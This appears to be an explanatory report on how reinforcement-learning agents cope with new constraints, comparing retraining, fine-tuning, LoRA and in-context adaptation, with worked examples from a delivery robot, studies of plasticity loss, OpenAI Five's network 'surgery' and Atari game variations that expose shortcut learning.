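# Retraining versus test-time adaptation in reinforcement learning: why agents rediscover new constraints from scratch

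## What is a new constraint, and what does it mean to adapt without retraining?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment (a game, a warehouse, a website), receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts learns to favour actions that bring more of it. Engineers have used this method to train game players and robot controllers, and to adjust large language models to people's preferences. Training usually stops before the agent is deployed, but the environment keeps changing, as when a corridor closes, a toll appears, or somebody revises a safety rule. The agent then faces a constraint that was not in its training. A constraint is any limit on what the agent can do, may do, or can do without penalty.

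Engineers can respond to a new constraint by retraining the agent, which means changing its internal numbers in a further training phase before they use it again. Alternatively, the agent can change its behaviour while it is in use, which researchers call test-time adaptation. An agent can adapt badly, though, running into the new constraint again and again as if nothing it had learned before were relevant.

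### The decision problem, with and without a budget

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building. Its state at any moment is where it is and what it is carrying. Its actions are the moves it can make, such as going through door 4. It earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 1 point for every minute on the way. One trip is an episode, and the robot's total points for the trip are the return.

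A robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as a function from what the agent observes to a probability for each action. The function is usually a neural network, whose adjustable numbers are called weights. Choosing an action takes one forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output. Changing the weights usually also takes a backward pass, which calculates how each weight contributed to the error. For a large network, the backward pass takes a lot of memory and computation.

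A policy also needs some way of looking past the next reward. The value function supplies it: the value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there onward if it keeps to its policy,

v(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | the agent starts in s],

where E is an average over chance, R₁ is the next reward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Standing behind door 4 may earn the robot nothing. The state still has a high value if the mail room is round the corner.

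A Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, a reward function r(s, a), a rule for where episodes start, and a transition function p(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this probability depends only on the current state and action. Solving a Markov decision process means finding a policy with the highest expected return.

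Nothing in this definition separates a slow trip from a dangerous one, since both just lower the score. The constrained Markov decision process adds a second signal. In the version that Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, use, the agent receives a cost C after each action alongside the reward R, and the user sets a budget δ for the whole episode. Over an episode of n steps the task is to

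maximise E[R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ] subject to E[C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ] ≤ δ.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count a limit on cumulative cost among the most popular ways to write a safety requirement. They attribute its popularity to the fact that cost adds up over time just as reward does, so an algorithm can combine the two into a single score, reward minus λ times cost, and apply its ordinary methods. Nobody has to know the right weight λ beforehand, because the algorithm raises it while the policy exceeds the cost limit and lowers it when the policy is below the limit.

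The E in front of the costs means that the budget limits the average cost, not the cost of any single action. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the problem that a policy can meet its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. Suppose the cost is 1 on any trip that uses a forbidden door, and the budget is 0.1 per trip. A robot that uses the door on one trip in ten meets the requirement exactly. Wachi and colleagues also describe a much stricter form, in which the cost of every step must stay under a threshold with probability 1. The two forms are equivalent when the budget is zero, because costs are never negative and their average can be zero only if the agent practically never incurs one.

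*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) also points out that the standard formulation typically fixes one budget. Budgeted Markov decision processes extend it to a range of budgets by making the agent's value estimates depend on the remaining budget. Without such an extension, even a tighter limit on a cost the agent was trained on is a new problem for the trained policy.

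### A stuck door, a fined door and a forbidden door

Suppose first that a door no longer opens. The transition function has changed. The action "go through door 7" used to put the robot on the other side and now leaves it where it was. This kind of constraint is an obstacle, and the environment enforces it. The feedback is quick and hard to miss, since the robot pushes and does not move. But it is not always conclusive, because a door that sticks one time in five can produce the same failed push as a door that has been bricked up.

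In another case, door 7 still opens normally, but the robot is fined for using it. The robot still gets where it wants to go, and its cameras and wheel sensors register nothing unusual. Only the reward or cost has changed, so the only feedback is a number, which may arrive at once or much later. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey of agents whose environment changes during use, notes that after such a change previously good trajectories become wrong demonstrations. A log of a hundred fast trips through door 7, which was an excellent guide last week, still accurately records where the door leads but is now a bad guide to choosing a route.

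The last case is a prohibition, where the door works and using it carries no penalty, but the robot must not use it. Neither the transition function nor the reward needs to change. The position paper *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications* (Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth, 2026) defines a hard constraint as a yes-or-no function of the state and the action, and treats soft preferences separately, as a cost that other considerations may outweigh. Its examples of changed requirements include a rule against picking up fragile items with more than a set gripping force, and a tool that now needs a supervisor's approval. A robot may break such a rule and see no ill effect, so it can remain unaware of the prohibition until someone tells it.

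A prohibition is different from a very large penalty, though many systems treat it as something close to one in training. Suppose door 7 saves the robot three minutes, worth 3 points. If the penalty for using the door is 2 points, the robot should use it. If the penalty is 50 points, the robot should stay away until a delivery is worth more than 50. If the door is forbidden, no saving justifies using it. A designer who wrote the prohibition as a penalty has therefore built a robot that will break the rule whenever the gain exceeds the penalty.

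Run and Ding insist on reporting what has changed separately from how visible the change is to the agent. The same fine could appear on a sign beside the door, on a meter that goes up as the robot passes, or on a bill that arrives after the trip. They warn against treating success in these settings as evidence of one ability. An agent that copes with the sign has mostly shown that it can follow an instruction, while coping with the late bill takes exploration and some way of working out which earlier action the bill was for.

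### Changing the weights, or changing what goes in

A policy whose only input is the present state has an awkward property. In the same state it returns the same action probabilities, trip after trip, whatever fines have come in. Its behaviour can change only if its weights change or if something more than the present state enters its input. (A filter outside the policy can also block an action, which is how Khandelwal and colleagues would enforce a prohibition, but somebody has to tell the filter what to block.)

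Full retraining changes the weights most thoroughly. Engineers add the new constraint to the training environment, usually a simulator, and train a policy from scratch. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and takes less time. Both count as retraining in the sense above because they happen in a training phase before engineers redeploy the agent. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues describe them as the usual response when a task has shifted too far from what the policy was trained on.

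Weights can also change during use. The agent takes one or more small steps of the form

θ′ = θ − α∇L,

where θ stands for the weights, L measures the error on recent experience, ∇L is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and α sets the size of the step. Often only a small part of the network moves. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a survey, separates a frozen backbone from the subset of parameters that such test-time training updates. This is test-time adaptation even though the weights move, which makes "without retraining" a slightly looser phrase than "with fixed weights".

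The remaining options do not change the weights. An agent can keep a memory outside the network, such as a file of past trips or a note that door 7 carries a fine. Retrieving the note when it is needed is harder than storing it. *In-Context Learning for Robots* distinguishes what the memory holds from the evidence that reaches the policy. A robot with a perfect archive will still incur the fine if nothing retrieves the right entry before it chooses a route.

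Finally, in-context adaptation keeps the weights fixed and relies on the interaction history that the agent can read. The policy changes from π(a | o), the probability of action a given observation o, to π(a | o, C), where the context C holds earlier observations, actions and rewards. The context can span several episodes, so the agent can use Monday's bill to choose Tuesday's route. Performance should then rise as relevant history accumulates, which Moeini, Wang and colleagues call in-context improvement. Stored memory often helps by adding earlier information to the current context that would otherwise have dropped out.

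An agent can receive a history as input without using it. Run and Ding propose a counterfactual test for this. In the robot's case, the test would place it at the same junction with two different histories, one in which trips through door 7 ended with a fine and one in which they did not. If the robot makes the same choice both times, it is ignoring the evidence. To pass, it must choose differently, and the difference must be an improvement under the rules that each history implies. A robot that becomes erratic whenever it has been fined would fail because its behavior changes without improving.

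Language models can also adapt in this way. A language model acts as an agent when it runs inside a harness, which is software that puts the task, the available tools and a record of earlier steps into the model's context window (the text it can process at once). The model replies with an action, and the harness carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. Observations, actions and feedback are all passed as text, and the model's weights stay fixed.

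How well an agent adapts without retraining depends largely on how the harness presents its past attempts. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) describes the context as a series of past attempts with their rewards, each converted to text by a rendering function. In the simplest case, which the paper calls direct in-context reinforcement learning, the function includes the raw record of every attempt and its reward. Other designs use summaries, such as "delivered parcel, 6 minutes, fined", which saves space but omits the list of doors.

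### Sixteen doors

The rest of this report uses one small problem as a common basis for comparison. A delivery robot has a map of a building with 16 doors and learned to make its deliveries there before anything changed. Now exactly one door carries a fine, and the robot knows this but doesn't know which door it is. The fined door stays the same from trip to trip, and the fine applies to every trip that uses it. The robot is charged only at the end of the trip, as a single sum with no door named, so if it went through six doors and receives a fine, any of the six could be the fined door.

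We also assume that the robot can choose a route through any set of doors. In a real building, corridors force some doors to be used together, but this assumption lets us ignore the floor plan and ask only how many trips the robot must make, and how many fines it must pay, before it can identify the door to avoid. In a harder variant, an unannounced rule change, nobody tells the robot that there is a fine, so it must first recognise that an unusual bill is evidence of a new rule.

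An agent rediscovers a constraint from scratch when it uses new trials to learn something that its earlier experience or training could have supplied. Suppose the robot learns on Monday that door 7 carries a fine, a technician clears its log overnight, and on Tuesday it has to search for the same door again. Or suppose it trained in hundreds of buildings where one door or another carried a fine, yet it still responds to its first fine in a new building by wandering at random. It couldn't have known from earlier trips which door to avoid in this building, but it could have learned in training how to search for it.

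Some fines are unavoidable and are part of ordinary learning. If nothing in the robot's records or training singles out door 7, it has to find out by making trips, some of which may result in a fine. It is easy to check a log file to see whether the agent once had this information, but much harder to tell what training on thousands of tasks could have taught a network. A count of fines means little unless it is compared with the number an agent would have paid if it had made full use of the same information.

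## What does it cost to retrain an agent for one new constraint?

An engineer can state in one short sentence that door 7 now carries a fine, but a trained policy contains no such statement to edit. The robot's knowledge of that door is spread across its value estimates for the door and for every corridor that leads there. If the policy is a neural network, these estimates depend on weights that also determine what the robot does in the rest of the building. Retraining has to change these numbers through experience, and most of the burden comes from how much experience that takes and what else changes in the process.

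### Six fines to change one estimate

Q-learning, a classic method, makes the slowness easy to see. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards, and it normally picks the action with the highest estimate. After each action it moves the estimate part of the way towards what just happened:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

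Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and the term in square brackets is the gap between the new evidence and the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of that gap the agent closes at each step.

Suppose the robot is in the lobby in front of door 7. On a scale from 0 to 1, it has learned that going through the door is worth 0.9 and that the other way out of the lobby is worth 0.5. The new fine cancels the whole benefit of the door, so the door's true value is now 0. (In the sixteen-door problem the fine arrives at the end of the trip. Here it arrives on the spot, which makes the robot's task easier.) With α = 0.1, every fined trip takes a tenth off the estimate, which after n trips is

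0.9 × 0.9ⁿ.

After five fined trips the estimate is 0.53, so the robot goes through the door a sixth time. That trip lowers the estimate to 0.48, and the robot switches. A person who knew the fine was permanent would have switched after the first fine.

A higher learning rate would help here. With α = 0.5, the estimate falls to 0.45 after a single fine. But the robot would also stop using a working door because someone had once blocked it with a trolley. With α = 0.01, the trolley would hardly change the estimate, but the robot would incur 59 fines. Engineers usually have to choose α without knowing whether the next surprise will be a temporary obstacle or a new rule.

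The robot must also correct its estimates for the places that lead to the lobby. Suppose it starts at a junction where one corridor leads to the lobby and another bypasses it by a route worth 0.6. The lobby corridor used to be worth 0.9 because door 7 was. It is now worth 0.5, so the robot should take the bypass. But Q-learning corrects the corridor's estimate using the lobby's estimate, which is itself still falling, rather than directly from the fine. If we ignore discounting (γ = 1) and keep α = 0.1, the corridor's estimate is still 0.80 when the robot pays its sixth and last fine. The robot then goes through the lobby and takes the slow way out on 11 more trips before the estimate drops below 0.6. The correction takes 17 trips in total, and it would take longer at a junction further back.

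### One correction disturbs other choices

This calculation assumed a table with a separate entry for every state and action, so correcting the value of door 7 did not change the value of door 12. A neural network computes every estimate from the same weights, so a step that lowers the value of door 7 also shifts the values of other doors, usually by small amounts. If two routes are close in value, a small shift can reverse the robot's choice.

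In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues measured how often such reversals happen. They trained agents on Atari games and compared each network with its own copy from one update earlier. In a typical run of DQN, a widely used neural-network version of Q-learning, a single update using only 32 recorded moves changed the preferred action in about 10% of all states. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates a change of that size would take, the median answer was 1,000.

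Much of this churn does no visible harm. Late in training, when the agents' scores no longer changed, each update still changed about 5% of preferred actions. Churn can also help by making the agent try different things. Scores often collapsed when the researchers removed both the churn and the deliberate random moves. Churn fell sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear model, and fell too when they used a training method that widens the gap between the best action and the next best. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* is about agents in training, though. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how churn in an agent's value estimates and churn in its policy affect each other and bias later updates.

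For the delivery robot, a reversal between two equally fast routes is harmless, but one that sends it through a forbidden door breaks a rule that the engineers never meant to change. After retraining the robot for door 7, they therefore have to test its behaviour at the other 15 doors as well, which adds to the work of retraining.

### Forgetting old tasks and learning new ones badly

If engineers train the robot for weeks only on trips near door 7, it may become worse at deliveries in the other wing. This is called catastrophic forgetting, where performance on earlier tasks falls once training no longer includes them. Engineers can guard against it by keeping the old tasks in the training mix, but then they must pay to train on those tasks again. According to *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), the most common way to add a substantial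 amount of new data is to discard the old network and train a new one on the old and new data together. The paper adds that each such retraining of a large language model may cost millions of dollars in computation.

Their own experiments concern another problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes worse at learning anything new, whether or not it remembers its old tasks. They turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long sequence of tasks, each of which required the network to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The network went through 1,200 training images 250 times, was tested on 200 others, and then moved on to the next pair. The tasks did not get harder, so falling accuracy meant that the network was learning less well. Its accuracy reached up to 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it performed about as badly as a linear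 network, which has no hidden layers, and at some learning rates it performed worse.

They also trained a network on five classes of images and added five more at a time until it had 100. They kept the old classes in the training data, so that forgetting could not explain the result, and compared the network at each stage with one trained from scratch on the same classes. At first the older network did better, because its earlier training helped. After 40 classes its advantage began to disappear, and at 100 classes it was 5% less accurate than the one trained from scratch.

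The experiment closest to adding a new constraint used a simulated ant-like robot that earned reward mainly for moving forwards. Every 2 million time steps, the friction between its feet and the floor changed abruptly to a random value between 0.02 and 2.00, so the robot had to adapt its walk. An agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. It also failed when the friction stayed constant. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot was failing in every episode. Long training can therefore damage a network even if the environment does not change. Dohare and colleagues point out that researchers typically stop such experiments at 3 million steps, just before performance starts to fall.

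Many units in the failing networks had become dormant. A typical dormant unit outputs zero whatever the input, so it receives no error signal and stops learning. Weights had also grown large, and the remaining units had become similar to one another. The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a very small number of the least-used units to random values during training. It preserved the network's ability to learn in the ImageNet sequence and, combined with a mild penalty on large weights, in the ant problem. On the 5,000th ImageNet task, the treated network reached its best accuracy after ten passes through the data, compared with about 125 for a network that started from scratch. However, continual backpropagation does nothing to prevent forgetting.

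These results are less worrying for someone who has only one new constraint to add. Dohare and colleagues say that the loss may not occur over a small number of tasks, and their image classifier benefited from its earlier training for the first 40 classes. The danger is greater for an operator who fine-tunes the same network for years, each time a door closes or a rule changes.

Research since then has not settled what causes plasticity loss. *AltNet* (2025) calls the precise cause unknown, and *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) notes that no single factor explains when the loss begins. Remedies also transfer poorly between settings. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) tested several on agents that learn only from their current policy's experience. Some did worse than no remedy, although a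 class of methods the paper calls "regenerative" helped consistently. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reduced the loss in DQN by changing the function that each unit computes, but the agent still couldn't reuse its past experience effectively because new learning interfered with old.

Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, report that the amount of randomness in a PPO agent's actions significantly affects plasticity loss. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added noise to three simulated control tasks. Noise could speed up plasticity loss in the harder tasks and slow it in easier ones. In the hardest noisy settings, unstable value estimates did more damage than lost plasticity, so an agent that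 fails to learn a new constraint may have a problem that no plasticity remedy will fix.

Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, suspect that the standard experiments exaggerate the loss of plasticity because their tasks change so suddenly. When they made the change gradual, for example by replacing a growing share of the old task's data with data from the new one, the loss became much smaller. They think a sudden change can leave the weights stuck in a poor solution to the new task, while small changes let them follow a good solution as it moves. I don't think gradual change protects a network completely, because Dohare and colleagues had also found the loss in a problem where the inputs changed slowly, though their learner had only five hidden units. For robots whose surroundings change suddenly, Liu and Mou suggest phasing the new conditions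 into training. OpenAI had done something similar years earlier in a much larger project.

### Ten months of training in a changing game

Over ten months in 2018 and 2019, OpenAI trained OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight for control of a map. During that time, the game's publisher released new versions with new items and altered rules, and OpenAI's engineers added parts of the game they had left out at the start. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes training from scratch as the safe and common response to such changes, but they came about every two weeks, too often for OpenAI to start over each time.

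Instead they performed what they called surgery, which converts the old network into one that fits the new environment and plays equally well. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx from inputs x, and the engineers want to add new inputs, such as the time until a certain event in the game. They widen the weight matrix from W to [W 0], so that the zeros multiply the new inputs and the layer's output stays the same. Further training then changes the zeros if the new inputs are useful. Random starting weights would have added noise, which could make the agent play badly and cause large updates that destroyed what it had learned.

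Some new versions of the game needed no special treatment, since the old policy played well enough to adapt with further training. Even so, Berner and colleagues preferred to introduce changes gradually, raising the share of training games that included them from zero to 100%. They had previously given the network control of "buyback", an action that a hand-written script had handled until then, in all games at once. At first the network used it worse than the script had. The agent then adapted its whole strategy to games in which friends and enemies alike misused buyback, and its overall skill dropped significantly. The engineers thought it would probably recover, but perhaps only by repeating a large part of the original training. When they phased the action in, they could watch the agent's rating and slow the change if the rating fell.

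OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019, after more than twenty successful "surgeries", in which the team transferred the trained weights to a changed model or environment and continued training. By then, its weight updates had used about 770 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second). The team then trained a new network, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the environment. Training took two months and about 150 petaflop/s-days, and Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

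OpenAI had good reason not to start afresh each time. Rerun used code and settings that the team had spent ten months working out. Berner and colleagues estimate that twenty fresh runs of two months each would have taken 40 months, though they admit that in practice they would have made fewer changes. But the network that had been through surgery levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun. Loss of plasticity could explain this, but the team did not test for it, and the older network had also been through many experimental changes of training settings.

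Only about 30% of the budget went to machines that updated the weights. Roughly 60% went to running the game and choosing the agent's moves, which produced the experience the agent learned from.

### How little a pass or a fail can teach

Experience is also the bottleneck for language models. Engineers usually train them with policy-gradient methods. The model attempts a task by producing a long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and a checker scores the attempt. The method then makes the tokens of a better-than-average attempt more likely and those of a worse one less likely. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes the score as a single number, often just pass or fail, given at the end of an attempt that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

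Information theory puts a limit on what such a score can teach. If the model succeeds with probability p, the result of one attempt carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. At a success rate of 50% this is 1 bit, the most that a yes-or-no answer can carry. At 10% it is 0.47 bits and at 1% about 0.08, because nearly every attempt fails and one more failure is hardly news. For comparison, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the yield of ordinary pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a text, at about 3 bits per token for most of the run.

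If a new constraint blocks the model's usual way of doing a task, its success rate may fall from 50% to 1% or even zero. Many systems make a group of attempts at the same task, say 32, and compare each score with the group's average. At a success rate of 1%, all 32 attempts fail about 72% of the time. When that happens, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the group.

*LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and colleagues, Thinking Machines, 2025) explains why the limit holds for models of any size. The attempt itself determines which weights the update would change and in what proportions. The score sets only the update's size and sign, so only these carry information about the reward. The article adds that this may apply only to policy-gradient methods with a single final reward. An agent that also learns to predict what it will observe could learn much more from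 each attempt. Even a few bits may be enough to change behavior considerably. The robot already knows how to use other doors, so it needs only enough evidence to choose one of them, not a new skill.

In practice, training still takes many attempts. In one Thinking Machines experiment, a model practised on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, or about 320,000 in all. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made 5.3 million. Those runs taught general problem-solving, so we can't infer much from them about how many attempts an agent would need to learn one new constraint. An agent's attempts can also take far longer than a written answer, since it may have to operate a browser or wait for a program to finish.

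Engineers can at least make each update cheaper. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W as it is and trains a small correction:

W′ = W + γBA,

where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W, and γ is here just a constant that scales the correction. If W has N rows and N columns, full fine-tuning takes about 3N² multiplications and additions per token: N² to compute the output, N² to pass the error back, and N² to work out the change to W. LoRA replaces the last of these with a much smaller calculation, so the total is slightly more than two thirds of the original. It also needs far less memory.

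Training fewer weights does not seem to reduce learning, at least in mathematics. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at rank 1, the smallest possible correction. For a model with 8 billion weights, that meant training about 3 million. The result depended on applying LoRA to all the layers and using a learning rate about ten times higher than usual. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* is a guide to reproducing it. Because the original weights stay intact, an operator can also remove the correction when door 7 becomes free again. While active, however, the correction can disturb other behaviour, just as full fine-tuning can.

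LoRA does not reduce the number of attempts, because it learns about as much from each one as full fine-tuning does. If a project spent 30% of its budget on weight updates, as OpenAI Five did, cutting that share by a third would lower the total by only about 10%.

### When retraining pays for itself

Whether to retrain is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let F be the fixed cost of retraining, including the tests afterwards. Let s be the rediscovery cost that it saves per episode, meaning what the agent would otherwise spend on working out the constraint again. Let N be the number of episodes in which the retrained agent will meet the constraint. Retraining pays when

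F < N × s.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose retraining costs $10,000 and saves $0.50 an episode. It breaks even after 20,000 episodes. A fleet of 100 robots, each running 20 episodes a day, would reach that number in ten days, while a single robot would need almost three years.

N is easy to overestimate because it counts only the episodes between the retrained agent's deployment and the next change to the constraint. Rerun took two months to train, in a project where the environment changed every week or two, so such a network would have been out of date by the time it was ready. Side effects also raise the break-even point. If retraining makes the agent slightly worse elsewhere, and this costs 0.10 dollars an episode, the net saving in the example falls to 0.40 dollars and the break-even point rises to 25,000 episodes.

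The saving s also depends on what the agent would do without retraining. The figure of 0.50 dollars an episode is based on an agent that starts every trip knowing nothing about the fine. If the agent could write "door 7 carries a fine" in its log after the first discovery and read the note before each later trip, it would pay the cost of discovering the fine only once, and retraining would save almost nothing.

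## Why does a trained policy fail when a rule changes slightly?

Until someone retrains the delivery robot or gives it a log to read, it acts on what it learned in the old building. Training rewards actions that worked in that building and never tests whether the robot knows the way to the mail room. So even a repainted door, which shouldn't matter to a robot that knows the way, may make it fail.

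Suppose a green lamp shines above every unlocked door in this building. A policy that checks the lock and a policy that checks the lamp choose the same doors and earn the same reward. If someone later disconnects the lamps, a robot using the first policy keeps delivering, but a robot using the second stops, even though every door works as before. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning, where a network relies on a cue that appeared alongside the right answer in training but isn't what makes the answer right.

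Nothing makes the network store a separate rule about locks, so what it learns about them can be mixed with what it learns about lamps, colours and the usual order of the doors. An agent could in principle treat both the lock and the lamp as possible explanations for why a door opens until it met an unlit door that opened, but ordinary training doesn't encourage this.

### Watching the wrong paddle

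The Atari game Pong is an unusually clear example. Each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the final score runs from −21 to 21. The computer opponent always moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the height of the opponent's paddle roughly indicates the height of the ball.

A simplified version of the agent's problem shows why reward cannot separate the two cues. Let b be the height of the ball and e the height of the opponent's paddle, and suppose the agent sends its own paddle to the height

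w₁b + w₂e.

In training, the opponent's height e is nearly equal to the ball's height b, so the agent aims correctly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. It earns the same reward whether it watches only the ball (w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0), only the opponent (w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1), or any mixture of the two. If the opponent is then held still at height e₀, the agent misses the ball by w₂(e₀ − b). This error is zero for an agent that watches only the ball, but an agent that watches only the opponent moves its paddle to e₀ wherever the ball is heading.

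In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested trained agents on a modified version of Pong. They could not edit the game's proprietary code, so they overwrote values in its memory while it ran. In their version, the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent has hit it back. DQN's score fell from 19 to −15 and PPO's from 18 to −15, while an agent that moves at random scores about −21. Delfosse and others had found the same weakness in Pong the year before.

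Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's choice, had not exposed the problem. They marked the ball and both paddles, as one would expect whether the agent understood the game or was using the opponent to find the ball.

Two versions of PPO that saw the game's objects with the background removed did much better, with scores falling from 18 and 19 to 12. They could also see the opponent, and its position was just as useful for predicting the ball's. So the reward alone does not determine which cue a network uses, and how the scene is presented probably matters, although these agents had also trained for fewer frames.

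More variety in training helps only if it breaks the link between the cue and the right action. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) cites the example of CoinRun, a game that generates new levels automatically. Agents trained on many different levels learned to run to the end of each one instead of going for the coin, because the coin was always at the end during training.

### Thirty small changes to seventeen games

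Farebrother, Machado and Bowling showed in 2018 that DQN agents do badly on harder versions of the Atari games they trained on. The added difficulty could explain that result, since people also do worse when a game gets harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore looked for changes that don't make a game harder. They tested agents on about 30 variations of 17 games, most of them simplifications. The standard agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games, and none of the agents could learn during the tests.

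They also recruited players online and analysed the results of 128 people on 15 of the games, with one variation each. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes as a test and the variation for another 15. The table gives some of the scores, first on the original game and then on the variation. IMPALA is another standard agent, with a more complex network than the others.

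| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Boxing: the player's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
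| River Raid: firing mostly disabled | 14,030 → 757 | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 | 2,407 → 13,223 |
| Bank Heist: two police cars in pursuit | 1,064 → 0 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People improved on 13 of the 15 games, usually by a wide margin. They did slightly worse on Bank Heist and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man. All six types of standard agent lost much of their score across the whole set of variations.

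IMPALA held up best among them. Its average on the variations stayed above the human reference, which is the score of professional game testers on the original games. But that average is an interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results, so it can leave out many complete failures. On 10 of the 15 games that people also played, IMPALA lost more than half its score. Blüml and colleagues suggest several features of its network and training that might explain its relative strength, but they did not test them separately.

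The researchers also tested agents that work with objects instead of raw pixels. SCoBots, for example, turn the screen into a list of objects with properties such as position, then use the list to choose an action. One version makes this choice with a decision tree. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, about 20%, and the decision-tree version lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Colour changes hardly affected the object-based agents, which is unsurprising where their input leaves colour out, but most changes to how a game works still hurt them badly. A list of objects removes some irrelevant cues but does not show which objects matter or why.

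Not every change lowered the agents' scores. When the researchers turned all the blocks in Breakout red, PPO scored 413, compared with 391 before. DQN's score in StarGunner rose from about 59,000 to 235,000 when the flying enemies stopped moving. Agents did worse across the 15 variations in the human study partly because the researchers picked cases in which most agents' scores fell and in which they expected people to hold steady or improve. The results therefore show that the contrast exists, but not how common it is among all possible small changes.

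### A lower score can have several causes

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. The case is strong for Pong, because the variation disables one particular cue without changing the ball. For Boxing, the conclusion depends more on what one thinks the agent should have learned. A network that has only controlled a white boxer has no evidence that colour is irrelevant, and a red boxer gives it an input unlike anything in its training. A person assumes that colour does not change what a boxer can do, but the reward in the original game did not train the network to assume this.

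Freeway suggests another kind of failure. The player guides a chicken across a road, and a car that hits it pushes it back. With all the cars standing still, DQN scored zero. In a different variation, which stops the cars at the edge, PPO and another version of DQN scored 39 and 40, better than on the original game. Perhaps these agents had learned to wait until a car has passed, which works on a moving road and leaves the chicken waiting for ever behind a parked one. (The study does not test this explanation, and one agent scored zero in both variations.)

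In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who, according to the game's manual, should climb to her joey. But Delfosse and colleagues found that punching the monkeys earns 4.5 times as many points, so an agent trained on the original game becomes good at punching monkeys instead. Removing the monkeys makes the way up safe and the game easier, but the agent fails because it never learned to climb to the joey. A misleading cue isn't needed to explain this failure.

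All three cases lower the score, but they need different repairs. A robot that watches lamps needs training in which the lamps sometimes fail. A robot that waits at parked trolleys needs experience with trolleys that don't move. A robot that never learned to use the stairs needs to learn to use them before anyone closes the lift.

### The people could learn and the agents could not

The human study tested people and agents under different conditions. A person had 15 minutes with the variation and could change tactics after each failed attempt. The agents had fixed weights and saw only the last few frames of the game, so they could not use anything from earlier attempts.

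The human scores make early mistakes harder to see because they use the interquartile mean of each person's episodes, which discards the worst quarter. If someone lost the first two of eight games while working out what had changed, those two games would not count. Participants also always played the original game first, so some of their improvement on the variation may come from ordinary practice. The consent form told them that the study was about how people respond to unknown changes, which gave them a reason to look for one. They also already knew a good deal about roads, cars and balls.

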